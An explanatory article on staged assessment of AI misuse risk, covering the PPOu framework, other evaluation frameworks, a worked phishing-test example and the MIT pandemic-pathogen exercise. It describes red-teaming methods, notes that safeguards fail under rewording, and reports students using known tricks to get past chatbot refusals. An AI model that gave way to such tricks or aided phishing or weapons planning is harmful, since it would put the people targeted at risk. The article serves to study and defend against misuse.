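# Staged assessment of AI misuse risk: plausibility, performance and observed use

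## What a staged assessment of misuse risk is

A staged assessment of misuse risk is a method for estimating how likely people are to use a particular AI system for a particular harmful purpose. The assessor asks in turn whether the system can do the harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way in practice. The best-known version comes from *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), which calls these stages plausibility, performance and observed use.

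Claims that a chatbot can help someone make a weapon appear fairly often in the news, and they show most clearly why the questions should be separated. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, made such a claim in his annual speech on threats to the UK. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) put the warning about biological weapons in its headline. LBC's longer account, *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, includes McCallum's description of this misuse as "not yet realised". He also said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He was therefore reporting one kind of misuse that people already attempt and warning of another that had not happened, but a reader of the headline alone could not tell them apart.

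The claim that a chatbot can help make a weapon might mean only that one has done so once, in a test. A June 2023 preprint described an exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and give instructions for building them. The paper drew attention from policymakers and the press. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the exercise did not compare the chatbot with other tools such as Google, and they think it is premature to draw any conclusions from it about the biological risk of AI.

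The claim might instead mean that the chatbot does the job well enough that a person with bad intentions would gain something by using it rather than a search engine or a textbook. The MIT exercise did not make that comparison. Later studies did, and Goldstein and Sastry describe the results as messier.

It might also mean that people are doing it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, adds that legitimate laboratories run experiments similar to some of these to prepare for pandemics. It also covers an alleged plot in India, where police suspected a doctor and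 others of using chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to produce the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them at all. Evidence that someone turned to an AI system for help with a weapon therefore doesn't show that the system was any good at it. The MIT result has a different limit, since it doesn't show that anyone outside a classroom would try.

### The PPOu framework

Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry published the framework in October 2024 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. At the time, Goldstein was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, and Sastry was at OpenAI. In 2025, CSET published a shorter version for policymakers, *How to Assess the Likelihood of Malicious Use of Advanced AI Systems*.

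Governments were then setting up AI safety institutes and asking them to assess misuse, but the methods were scattered across largely unrelated fields. Computer security had adversarial testing, the social sciences had experiments, and journalists and investigators had their own ways of finding out what criminals do. Experts disagreed about how much bad actors would misuse AI, how useful it would be to them compared with ordinary tools, and how fast it would improve. People still cited misuse in debates over whether to restrict access to models, how to regulate them, and whether to halt the development of more capable ones. Goldstein and Sastry thought it was often unclear whether people were too worried about misuse or not worried enough.

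The paper lists four uses for its scheme. It can help policymakers and researchers understand existing methods and which kinds of evidence are hard to get. New AI companies can use it to plan tests before a release. Specialists from other disciplines can see where their skills fit, because the scheme is organised around methods. It also provides a set of questions to ask about any newly identified misuse.

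In the table, as in the rest of the framework, X is the AI system and Y is the harmful use.

| Stage | Question | Common methods | Uncertainty it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can X do Y, or something close to it, even once? | Red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the system do harm; probing by other AI systems | Whether the misuse is feasible |
| Performance | How well does X do Y? | Fixed sets of test questions; laboratory, survey and field experiments; estimates of what a bad actor would gain | How useful X is: its quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, and its advantage over other means |
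| Observed use | Do people use X for Y in the real world? | Monitoring by the companies that run the systems; investigations by journalists and researchers; analysis of incident databases | Who misuses X, for what exactly and how often |

Each stage leaves some questions unanswered. A successful plausibility test does not show whether anyone would want to use X for Y, given the alternatives. A good performance result does not show which actors will try, or how they will fare against the defences they meet. Records of real misuse cover current systems and people, and may be a poor guide to the next system or to a variant of Y. Goldstein and Sastry therefore advise policymakers not to rely on any single stage.

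### Basic terms

Phishing means sending people deceptive messages to get their passwords or money. The question "Does AI make phishing worse?", for example, is too broad to test as it stands. System X has to be one system in one condition: a given version, with or without tools such as web search, and with its safeguards on or off. Misuse Y has to be one specific harmful use, such as writing emails that lead hospital staff to type their passwords into a fake page.

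Misuse is deliberate, so a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine does harm without being misused. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early survey, loosely defined malicious use as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and distinguished it from unintentional harms such as algorithmic bias. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also exclude accidents and cover only deliberate harm to public safety or national security. Goldstein and Sastry set no such threshold for harm and include, for example, the production of hate speech, but they consider only general-purpose systems, not tools built for one narrow harmful task.

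A threat actor is a person or group who might carry out Y, and the assessor describes them by skill, resources and intent. A threat model is a written account of who would do Y, by what steps, and where X would help. The choice of threat model can change what the assessor needs to test. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon needs explanations and help when something goes wrong, while a laboratory that already employs specialists needs neither. Filippa Lentzos, who works on science and international security at King's College London, expects AI to amplify the expertise such a laboratory already has, and Digi24 reports that experts regard this as the more immediate danger. An assessor who tested only whether a chatbot can coach beginners would miss this danger.

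Safeguards are measures meant to keep a user from Y, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and closing accounts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes them as often brittle, because a model that declines a harmful request will often comply once an adversary rewords it or adds some text. McCallum worried about unsophisticated actors because he expected them to gain capability if the guardrails did not work as intended. Results for X with safeguards on and with safeguards off are results about two different systems, so a claim about "the model" is hard to use unless it specifies which one the testers had.

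The baseline is what the threat actor could achieve without X, using search engines, existing software or help from other people. Uplift is the improvement over the baseline that access to X gives. In a hypothetical example, a fraudster sends 100 emails from an old template and 20 recipients fall for them. With X, 26 do. The uplift is 6 percentage points, or 30 per cent of the baseline. Reporting only the 26 would credit X with 20 victims the fraudster would have deceived without it.

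Marginal risk is the risk that X adds to the risk that exists without it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft addresses only this kind of risk. Marginal risk can differ greatly from uplift, which concerns what one actor can do with X. It also depends on how many such actors there are, whether they use X, and what obstacles they face afterwards. If the hospital's staff need a physical key as well as a password to log in, the stolen passwords are of little use, and the marginal risk may be close to zero even if the uplift is large.

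### Likelihood and severity, capability and risk

In the usual definition, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest way of combining them is to multiply:

expected harm = likelihood × severity

PPOu covers only likelihood, and CSET leaves severity to other research. This omission matters when an assessor ranks misuses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one misuse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill 10,000 people, while another is certain to happen that year and would kill two. Ranking them by likelihood would put the second first, even though the first has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, compared with two for the second. An assessor can also learn something about severity from observed cases, as Goldstein and Sastry note, but their framework has no procedure for estimating it.

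*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, starts from tests of what AI systems can do and estimates how many people might die each year in epidemics caused by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, reviewed the report and gave median estimates similar to its own. All the forecasts were highly uncertain. The agreement is also somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the reviewers were responding to the same report and may have relied on its assumptions.

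Capability is a different thing from risk again. It belongs to the system, whereas risk also depends on the people and circumstances around the system. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives several reasons why a worrying test result need not mean a large risk:

- A public harm usually requires a whole chain of tasks, and the model may help with only some of them.
- Many harms also need equipment, a means of distribution or difficult work in the physical world.
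- Bad actors may already have tools that suit them better than the model does.
- Existing controls, such as those on dangerous materials, may do more to determine what happens than anything about the model.

Phishing shows how wide the gap can be. Language models write fluent, persuasive text, and *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) cites reports from developers that some threat actors use them for phishing and for research on victims. Yet two sets of figures show no jump in phishing after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023 over 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit body, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop. This is decent evidence against inferring a large rise in phishing from a model's ability to write phishing emails. But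 the figures cover only the first year or so of a technology that has since changed a great deal, and a count of reported attacks would not show whether each attack had become more likely to succeed.

In biology, too, a system can be capable without adding much to the danger. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged in September 2026 that models like Claude had so far had a fairly limited net effect on biosecurity risk, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He thought this could change as models designed specifically for biological research improve. His judgement is about marginal risk, so it is compatible with chatbots knowing a lot of biology.

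### Why the stages come in this order

The assessment is staged partly because there is no point in measuring how well an AI system does a task it cannot do at all. The other reasons are practical, since the kinds of evidence differ in the resources needed to gather them, when they become available and how directly they bear on the question.

Plausibility tests can take place before a system is released to the public, and they are quicker than performance studies. Performance studies can also start before release, but good ones are slow. Experiments with human participants are expensive, although a fixed set of test questions is cheap to run once somebody has written it. Evidence of observed use generally has to wait until people outside the company have the system, and by then some of the harm may already have happened.

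Evidence of actual misuse comes later than test results, but it is more direct. In a test, the assessor has to assume what a criminal or terrorist would try to do with X. A documented case of misuse requires no such assumption, although many cases go undetected and the known ones may not be typical. Because this evidence comes later, a developer deciding whether to release a system must rely largely on less direct evidence. The best real-world evidence at that point is usually a record of how people misused earlier systems.

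Goldstein and Sastry say that their scheme is more linear than real assessment, which is iterative. Because performance tests take so long, investigators may be looking for real misuse while the tests are still running. A case of real misuse may also prompt red-teamers to test something nobody had thought of before the release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also describes managing misuse risk as iterative. The stages are best read as a sequence of questions, several of which are often investigated at once.

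The framework is worded generally, but Goldstein and Sastry mainly discuss human uses of X. They say much less about automated uses, where a system acts as an agent and carries out long tasks with little supervision. The threat actor in a PPOu assessment is normally a person or group with a purpose, and the assessor estimates what such people will do. The framework fits reasonably well when a person directs an AI agent to break into a company's network, but not when an agent breaks in while pursuing some other task, without anyone having wanted it to, because there is no human intent for the assessor to examine. McCallum made the same distinction in his speech, separating the misuse of AI by human adversaries from, as LBC quotes him, "the potential risks posed by AI itself".

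## Before testing: choosing a framework and stating the question

Before testing a system, an assessor has to choose a framework and decide exactly what to ask. Several organisations have published frameworks, which cover different parts of an assessment. The wording of the question matters as much as the framework, because no test can settle a question as broad as whether "AI helps criminals".

### Four frameworks compared

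PPOu is one of four general schemes that an assessor is likely to come across. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for working out how much misuse risk an openly released model adds. NIST AI 800-1, a set of draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives developers seven objectives. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) promise to identify and analyse the most serious risks of their models and to decide whether those risks are acceptable. Other schemes, such as SaferAI's risk model and Google DeepMind's cyber framework, cover only computer attacks.

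| Framework | PPOu questions it covers | What it adds | What it omits | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOu | All three | Methods matched to each question | Severity, mitigations, a decision rule | Researchers planning studies, and readers of other people's |
| Six-step marginal-risk framework | Mainly performance, as the advantage over existing means; draws on real cases where there are any | Existing defences and the ease of building new ones | Test methods, the benefits of release, a decision rule | People debating whether to release a model openly |
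| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | All three | Severity, safeguards, security, disclosure | A common threshold for unacceptable risk | Developers, from before training until after release |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | All three, for systemic risks | Severity and a commitment not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Smaller-scale misuse, a common threshold | Companies offering the most capable models in the EU |

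Kapoor and colleagues wrote about models whose weights the public can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware. The developer can't take them back or see what people do with them, and users can retrain the model until its safeguards stop working. The six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, are:

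1. Identify the threat: the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who would do so and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against any added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

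PPOu has no separate steps for defences, although defences can change the conclusion. A model may write excellent phishing emails, but email services and operating systems have filters that look for phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. If the filters catch most of the new emails, the marginal risk is small. In other cases, the defences may fail under the extra load. For example, Kapoor and colleagues warned that AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police units that deal with it.

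They applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse: spear-phishing (phishing tailored to a particular victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual images, and child sexual abuse material. They judged the risk analysis incomplete in six of the seven. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, and claimed only that these studies, taken individually, did not show that open models had increased the risk to society.

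This helps to explain why researchers disagreed without addressing each other's claims. One group had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Another had pointed out that the same information was already on the internet. Both were right, since the first finding was about what the models could do and the second was about the baseline. Scoring the seven studies involves judgement, though, and another group might have been more generous about what counts as complete. Kapoor and colleagues both designed and applied the criteria, and some of the group worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

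Kapoor and colleagues also analysed two misuses themselves and reached opposite conclusions. One was the automated search for weaknesses in software. Attackers already had tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Defenders could use the same tools to find and repair the weaknesses first. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk to be low. Their judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. The analysis would need to be repeated before applying its conclusion to current models.

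The other was the alteration of photographs to make sexual images of real people. People could already do this with Photoshop or face-swapping software, and had used a single bot on the messaging service Telegram to make more than 100,000 such images. But open image models let users train a version on one person, after which somebody with no expertise could produce the images on a laptop or phone. There had already been several incidents, and the models were too widespread to recall. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable. They thought it was more realistic to act against the distribution of the images, and of models tailored to make them, than to try to stop people having image models.

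The framework does not determine whether to release a model, as its developers acknowledge. That decision would also require an estimate of the benefits of release. It also depends on what the assessor compares the open model with. The model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine, but very little compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get round.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote for the companies that build models, so its draft covers the whole life of a model. Its seven objectives are for companies to identify potential misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond to misuse afterwards, and tell the public and other companies how they did all this. Plausibility and performance come mainly under measurement, and observed use under monitoring.

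The draft departs from the strict PPOu order by bringing in evidence of real misuse at the start. Before training a model, the developer studies similar models already in public use, which the institute calls proxy models, to learn how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards hold. The developer then writes threat profiles, each naming the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks where the model could help, and the harm itself. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, compared with what the actor could do using existing tools. The institute also suggests a step that PPOu lacks, which is to check past estimates against what happened once the earlier models were in use.

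The draft's decision rule is loose. A developer that cannot manage the risk adequately should consider changing or delaying the release. It should also consider leaving a margin of safety, because people will find new ways to misuse the model once it is out. The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks. But each organisation judges adequacy by its own tolerance for risk, so two companies could both follow the guidelines and make opposite decisions about the same test results. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, broadly welcomed the guidelines in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) but asked for five changes, the first about risk thresholds.

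The guidelines are voluntary and appear never to have got past the draft stage. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute published a first draft in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 experts, and released the second draft on 15 January 2025. The last event in the timeline of Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is the end of the comment period on 15 March. NIST's slides on its AI evaluation work from March 2026 listed AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1 (NIST, 2026).

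According to NIST, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. On 16 October 2026, it and two other US agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, that guidance covers agents that take significant actions without being instructed to, which is a different problem from misuse. An assessor can still use the draft of AI 800-1 as a careful checklist, but should cite it as a draft.

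The EU Code is also voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act places these duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm that come with the most capable models.

Under the Code, the company begins risk identification by listing the systemic risks that its model might pose. It must also consider four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model, which is not a form of misuse. For each risk, the company writes scenarios that describe how the harm could come about.

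In the analysis, the company gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, from sources such as research literature, incident records and interviews with experts. It also tests the model, works out the pathways to harm, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and monitors the model after release. Together these activities cover all three PPOu questions, although the Code does not arrange them in that order.

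The Code goes further than the other three frameworks on risk acceptance. The company must define in advance what risk it will accept, normally as a series of tiers based on measurable capabilities. It adds a safety margin, partly because testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead with developing or selling the model until it has dealt with the problem. The weakness is that the company sets the tiers itself, though it must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

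The frameworks can be combined. A university group with one research question can plan its study with PPOu and add the steps on defences from Kapoor and colleagues when interpreting the result. A large developer selling in the EU needs a procedure for making decisions as well as evidence, so it will probably start from the Code. Whichever framework the assessor uses, they must first decide which misuses to examine.

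### Finding candidate misuses

Goldstein and Sastry call this task Stage 0 because it comes before the three stages. System X is usually obvious, since it is the model in training or the product about to go on sale. Misuse Y is much harder to choose because a general-purpose system has an almost endless number of harmful uses. Goldstein and Sastry suggest five ways to draw up a list of candidate misuses.

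- **Ask experts in different fields.** A fraud investigator knows which part of a scam takes the most work, and an AI engineer usually doesn't. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests letting experts experiment freely with unfinished versions of a model, so that they can look for dangers while it is still in training.
- **Study past misuse of related technologies.** The previous generation of AI systems is the obvious place to look, but older tools are useful too. Anyone who knew how people had used Photoshop to make sexual images of others could have predicted the same use of image models.
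- **Work down from a taxonomy.** Brundage and colleagues, for example, divided the threats from malicious AI into digital, physical and political security. These headings are far too broad to test. The assessor has to go down several levels, from political security to deception and from there to something like flooding a public consultation with comments from invented citizens.
- **Look at what worries policymakers.** This makes it more likely that the assessment will bear on a real decision. It also tends to favour whatever has been in the news.
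- **Use threat modelling on a high-risk system.** Here the assessor begins with the target. For a hospital's computer network, this means listing the points where an intruder could get in and asking at each one whether X would make the job easier.

Threat modelling seems the most likely of these routes to find a misuse that nobody has described, because it starts from the target's weaknesses. The others depend more on what people have already seen, written down or worried about. But they are quicker, and an assessor who skips them may spend weeks identifying a scam that is already well known.

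This search usually produces a list that mixes whole fields of crime with single tasks. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers who discuss the cybersecurity risks of open models often lump different threats together. Writing malicious software and finding weaknesses in other people's software, for instance, need separate analyses because the existing tools and defences differ. An entry such as "cybercrime" therefore has to be split into several before anyone can test it.

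### Turning a worry into a testable question

A testable question specifies five things: the system, the misuse, the threat actor, the baseline and the success criterion. The first four were defined earlier. The success criterion is the result that will count as a yes, and the assessor should set it before seeing any results. Similarly, in Goldstein and Sastry's account of plausibility testing, testers have to specify what it would mean for X to "do" Y before they try it. Without a criterion, testers who get partly useful advice from a chatbot can report the result as a success or a failure, depending on what they expected.

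The claim "AI helps with phishing" specifies none of the five. "Helps" could mean that the emails are more convincing, or only that they take less time to write. The table shows one way to make the claim specific, using the hospital example from the previous section.

| Part of the question | Choice in this example | Why the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| System X | One version of a commercial chatbot, used through an ordinary paid account, with safeguards on and web search off | With web search on, X could also research the victims |
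| Misuse Y | Writing emails that lead hospital staff to type their passwords into a fake page | A telephone scam would need a voice system and a different test |
| Threat actor | One fraudster with a week to spend, a budget of 200 dollars, no programming skills and weak English | An intelligence service already employs fluent writers, so X might add little |
| Baseline | The same fraudster with old email templates, a search engine and translation software | Comparing X with no tools at all would exaggerate what it adds |
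| Success criterion | At least 3 more passwords per 100 emails sent than with the baseline | Counting only the emails that arrive would ignore the hospital's filters |

The full question is, "Can a fraudster with weak English, no programming skills, a week and 200 dollars obtain at least 3 more hospital passwords per 100 emails sent by writing the emails with this version of the chatbot, with safeguards on and web search off, than by using templates, a search engine and translation software?" The question is long, but it is specific enough that two groups of researchers could test it separately and know whether their results agreed.

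They could test it without harming anybody. Many employers already send their staff fake phishing emails as training, and Goldstein and Sastry suggest that researchers work with companies to include AI-generated messages in these exercises. Volunteers with the right level of English and no programming skills would play the fraudster, half of them with the chatbot and half without. The fake page would record that someone had typed a password but would not store it.

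The success criterion must be worded carefully, because a small change can reverse the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group sends 1,000 emails. The filters stop 400 of the emails written with ordinary tools, and 60 of the 600 people who receive one give up their passwords. The chatbot's emails are more persuasive but look more alike, so the filters stop 500, and 70 of the 500 recipients give up their passwords. The chatbot therefore improves the result if success means obtaining passwords, but worsens it if success means getting past the filters.

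| | Ordinary tools | With X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords per 100 emails delivered | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Passwords per 100 emails sent | 6 | 7 | 1 |

X beats the baseline by 4 per 100 emails delivered, which meets the criterion of 3. It beats the baseline by only 1 per 100 emails sent, which fails the criterion and could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Emails delivered is the better measure for someone studying persuasion, and emails sent is better for a hospital that wants to know how many passwords it will lose. A researcher who chose between them after seeing the results could report whichever answer seemed more interesting.

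The figure of 3 is also a judgement. A hospital where one stolen password opens every patient record might set it lower, while one that also requires a physical key might accept a much larger increase. The assessor should state both the figure and the reason for it, so that readers with other needs can set their own.

The same specification works at all three stages, with a different criterion for each. At the plausibility stage it might be enough for the chatbot to write one email that an experienced fraud investigator considers usable. The exercise with hospital staff belongs to the performance stage. For observed use, the assessor would ask whether anyone, including the company that runs the chatbot, has found people using this version to write such emails to hospitals. The three answers can be combined if the wording of X, Y and the actor stays the same throughout. Otherwise, the assessor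 may combine a plausibility result for one system with a real case involving another.

The answer covers only the question as stated. A result for a lone fraudster, for example, doesn't transfer to a criminal company with its own translators. In its guidance on automated searches for software weaknesses, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends separate threat profiles for a criminal organisation and a government because they might use the capability in different ways.

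### Deciding what to test first

Splitting up vague worries in this way quickly produces more questions than an assessor can answer, so the assessor needs a way to choose among them. For example, three versions of a system, four misuses and three kinds of threat actor give 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 questions, and some would need an experiment lasting months.

OpenAI published one set of criteria in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it decided which dangerous capabilities to track. A capability had to meet five conditions:

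- **Plausible:** OpenAI could identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it could build or adopt tests that closely followed the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not already bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools that existed before advanced AI. OpenAI gave the tools available in 2021 as an example.
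- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm would be felt at once, or nobody would have a practical way of putting it right afterwards.

"Plausible" has a weaker meaning here than in PPOu. OpenAI required only a believable route to harm, not a test of the system. The criteria therefore suit Stage 0, which is for deciding which tests are worth running.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the conditions, and OpenAI tracked all three. It put some other subjects, including nuclear and radiological weapons, into a separate group for further research. It no longer tracked persuasion, which had been on the list in the first version of the framework. The EU Code, published three months later, named harmful manipulation as one of the four risks that every signatory must examine. Because one framework can require a subject that another leaves off its main list,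 readers need to know how an assessor drew up the list before drawing conclusions from an omission.

The hospital phishing question would fail at least two of OpenAI's conditions. A few stolen passwords would not normally kill thousands of people, and fraudsters were stealing passwords by email long before 2021. Excluding the question makes sense for a company looking for catastrophic risks. The same conditions would be wrong for a hospital or an email provider, because ordinary phishing may be the attack they see most often. They can keep the conditions on plausibility and measurement, and lower the severity threshold to a level that matters to them.

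The condition on measurement is sensible, but it can exclude dangerous misuses. Some misuses are hard to measure because the harm builds up slowly or because a realistic experiment would be unethical, and neither reason makes them less dangerous. If the assessor drops them, the final report will lean towards whatever was easy to test. It is better to list them separately, with the reason nobody has tested them. OpenAI's research group did something similar for risks that did not yet meet its conditions.

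The U.S. AI Safety Institute instead estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat profile. The estimates account for how many malicious actors there may be, how willing and able they are, what physical materials they would need and how well prepared society is. They also account for whether the model would let these actors act more often, more cheaply or on a larger scale. This method lets the assessor rank threats, whereas OpenAI's conditions give only a yes or no for each item. However, it requires many more guesses when the assessor has little evidence. A reasonable compromise is to use a few conditions to remove the clearly unsuitable candidates and then make rough estimates for the rest.

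The two methods also use different baselines, which could matter a great deal over several generations of models. The institute counts existing AI models among the tools a threat actor already has. OpenAI's example baseline for "net new" was the tools available in 2021, which left out almost all of today's chatbots. Suppose that five successive models each add 2 stolen passwords per 100 emails. The fifth model then adds 10 compared with the tools of 2021, but an assessor who compared each model with its predecessor would report a small marginal risk all five times, because no single increase reaches the threshold of 3 in the phishing question.

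The recent baseline is the relevant one for deciding whether to release another model, because the older models would remain available even if that one were withheld. The fixed baseline is better for judging how much AI as a whole has changed the danger and whether defences need to improve. Assessors should report both comparisons if they can, or at least give the date of the tools in the baseline.

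Evaluators can order questions of similar importance by cost. The institute suggests starting with automated or other inexpensive tests, which may be enough to indicate that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Evaluators can then reserve more expensive and precise measurements for cases where the first results are worrying or inconclusive.

### Misuses nobody thought of

However good an assessment is, it can cover only the misuses somebody has thought of. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of whether an AI system that can synthesise voices and has access to a radio could break into the channels used by the US Federal Aviation Administration and cause a catastrophic accident. If nobody asks that question, red-teamers may never look for the necessary capabilities, and nobody will run an experiment to see whether pilots would believe the false voice.

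The example also shows why such gaps are easy to leave. A specialist in synthetic speech might think of telephone fraud, and a specialist in aviation safety might think of someone with a stolen radio, but seeing the danger requires combining the two ideas. General-purpose systems make many such combinations possible, especially once developers connect them to tools the systems' original designers did not have in mind.

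People can also foresee a danger and be wrong about who will cause it. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, US government analysts worried that the Soviet Union would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. This did not happen, but criminals used encryption to hide their crimes, including the sexual abuse of children. A list of threats from that time might well have included encryption and still have missed its use by criminals.

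Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their framework, which deals with known risks and cannot account for risks that nobody yet understands. The EU Code tries to reduce the problem by requiring companies to search for systemic risks beyond the four it names. A company that searches harder will find more, but neither the company nor anyone checking its work can tell how many risks remain unfound.

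Assessors can at least shorten the time between when a new misuse appears and when it is first tested. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends having a plan to add threat profiles as research reveals new risks, giving users and outside researchers ways to report problems, and rewarding people who find flaws in a model.

Readers told only that "the system passed its misuse tests" may make the common mistake of assuming that the testers covered everything important. If the assessor also lists the questions the testers asked and the misuses they considered but left out, an outsider can notice what is missing from both lists, such as misuse involving air-traffic radio.

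## Plausibility: can the system do it at all?

For the hospital phishing question, plausibility testers only need to find out whether the chatbot can write one usable email. If it can, the hospital still doesn't know how many passwords it would lose. If they get no usable email, the chatbot may be unable to write one, or the testers may have asked badly or too few times.

### Running the test

Goldstein and Sastry describe three steps: work out which skills misuse Y requires, specify what would count as doing Y, and try to get system X to do it. Recording near misses and making a decision at the end bring the total to five.

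1. List the subskills. The phishing email needs fluent English, the tone of a hospital's IT department and a believable reason for the reader to act quickly.
2. Define success before the first attempt, and decide who will judge it.
3. Have experts try. A fraud investigator knows what a convincing email looks like, and an AI engineer knows how to get one out of the model, so the team should include both. They vary the wording, ask for parts of the task separately and use any tools that the definition of X allows.
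4. Record near misses. Suppose the chatbot refuses 19 times and then writes an email with one mistake that a fraudster could correct in a minute. "No success in 20 tries" would be accurate but misleading.
5. Decide whether Y is plausible, and report how hard the testers tried.

The threat actor in the example is a fraudster with weak English and no programming skills, but the assessor uses experts at this stage to find out what X can do at all. In the performance stage, the assessor examines whether the fraudster could get the same result.

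Testers often can't attempt the harmful task itself because it would be illegal or dangerous, so they use a proxy task, which is a safe or simplified substitute. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes several kinds. Testers can replace the dangerous element with a harmless one that requires the same skills, such as a safe biological agent with properties similar to those of a weapon. They can also test one difficult step of a longer process, or a loosely related task that experts are confident is much easier than the harmful one.

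The evidence from a proxy task depends on its difficulty. If the system fails a proxy that is easier than the real harm, it will probably fail at the harm too, but a success is little evidence that it can cause the harm. If the proxy is at least as hard as the harm, a success is good evidence that the system can cause it, and a failure is weak evidence that it can't. Assessors who hope to show that a system is safe should therefore choose easy proxies. For red-teaming, the institute recommends a proxy no harder to achieve than the real harm, including any difficulty that the safeguards add.

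A harmless proxy task can also fail to trigger a chatbot's safeguards. For example, a chatbot that writes a good password reminder for hospital staff probably has the skills to write a fake one, but it may refuse to. The genuine reminder therefore tests the chatbot's ability, and testers need to request the fake separately to find out whether the safeguards block it.

### What one success leaves open

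*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports a well-known positive result from a classroom exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four students spent an hour asking chatbots to help them plan a pandemic, and the chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens. The students had no relevant technical background, and those with graduate training in the sciences did not take part. They had access to GPT-4, limited to 25 questions, and several other chatbots.

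The chatbots answered most of the groups' questions freely. Two of the three groups used known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals. This was reasonable evidence that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject with beginners.

The exercise by Soice and colleagues provides limited evidence about the danger of a pandemic. They acknowledge that it was qualitative, without pre-registration, repeated prompts or detailed records. They based the paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour. It had no comparison group, which later trials added, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices.

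The exercise also ended at planning. Nobody attempted the laboratory work, which takes different skills from finding information and is probably much harder for a beginner. The paper concedes that chatbots could not yet reliably guide non-experts through causing a pandemic, and that none of the four pathogens was an especially likely source of a deliberate pandemic. The smallpox virus would cause one if released, but it is out of reach for non-scientists, and the chatbots failed to mention one of the obstacles. The other three pathogens might not spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

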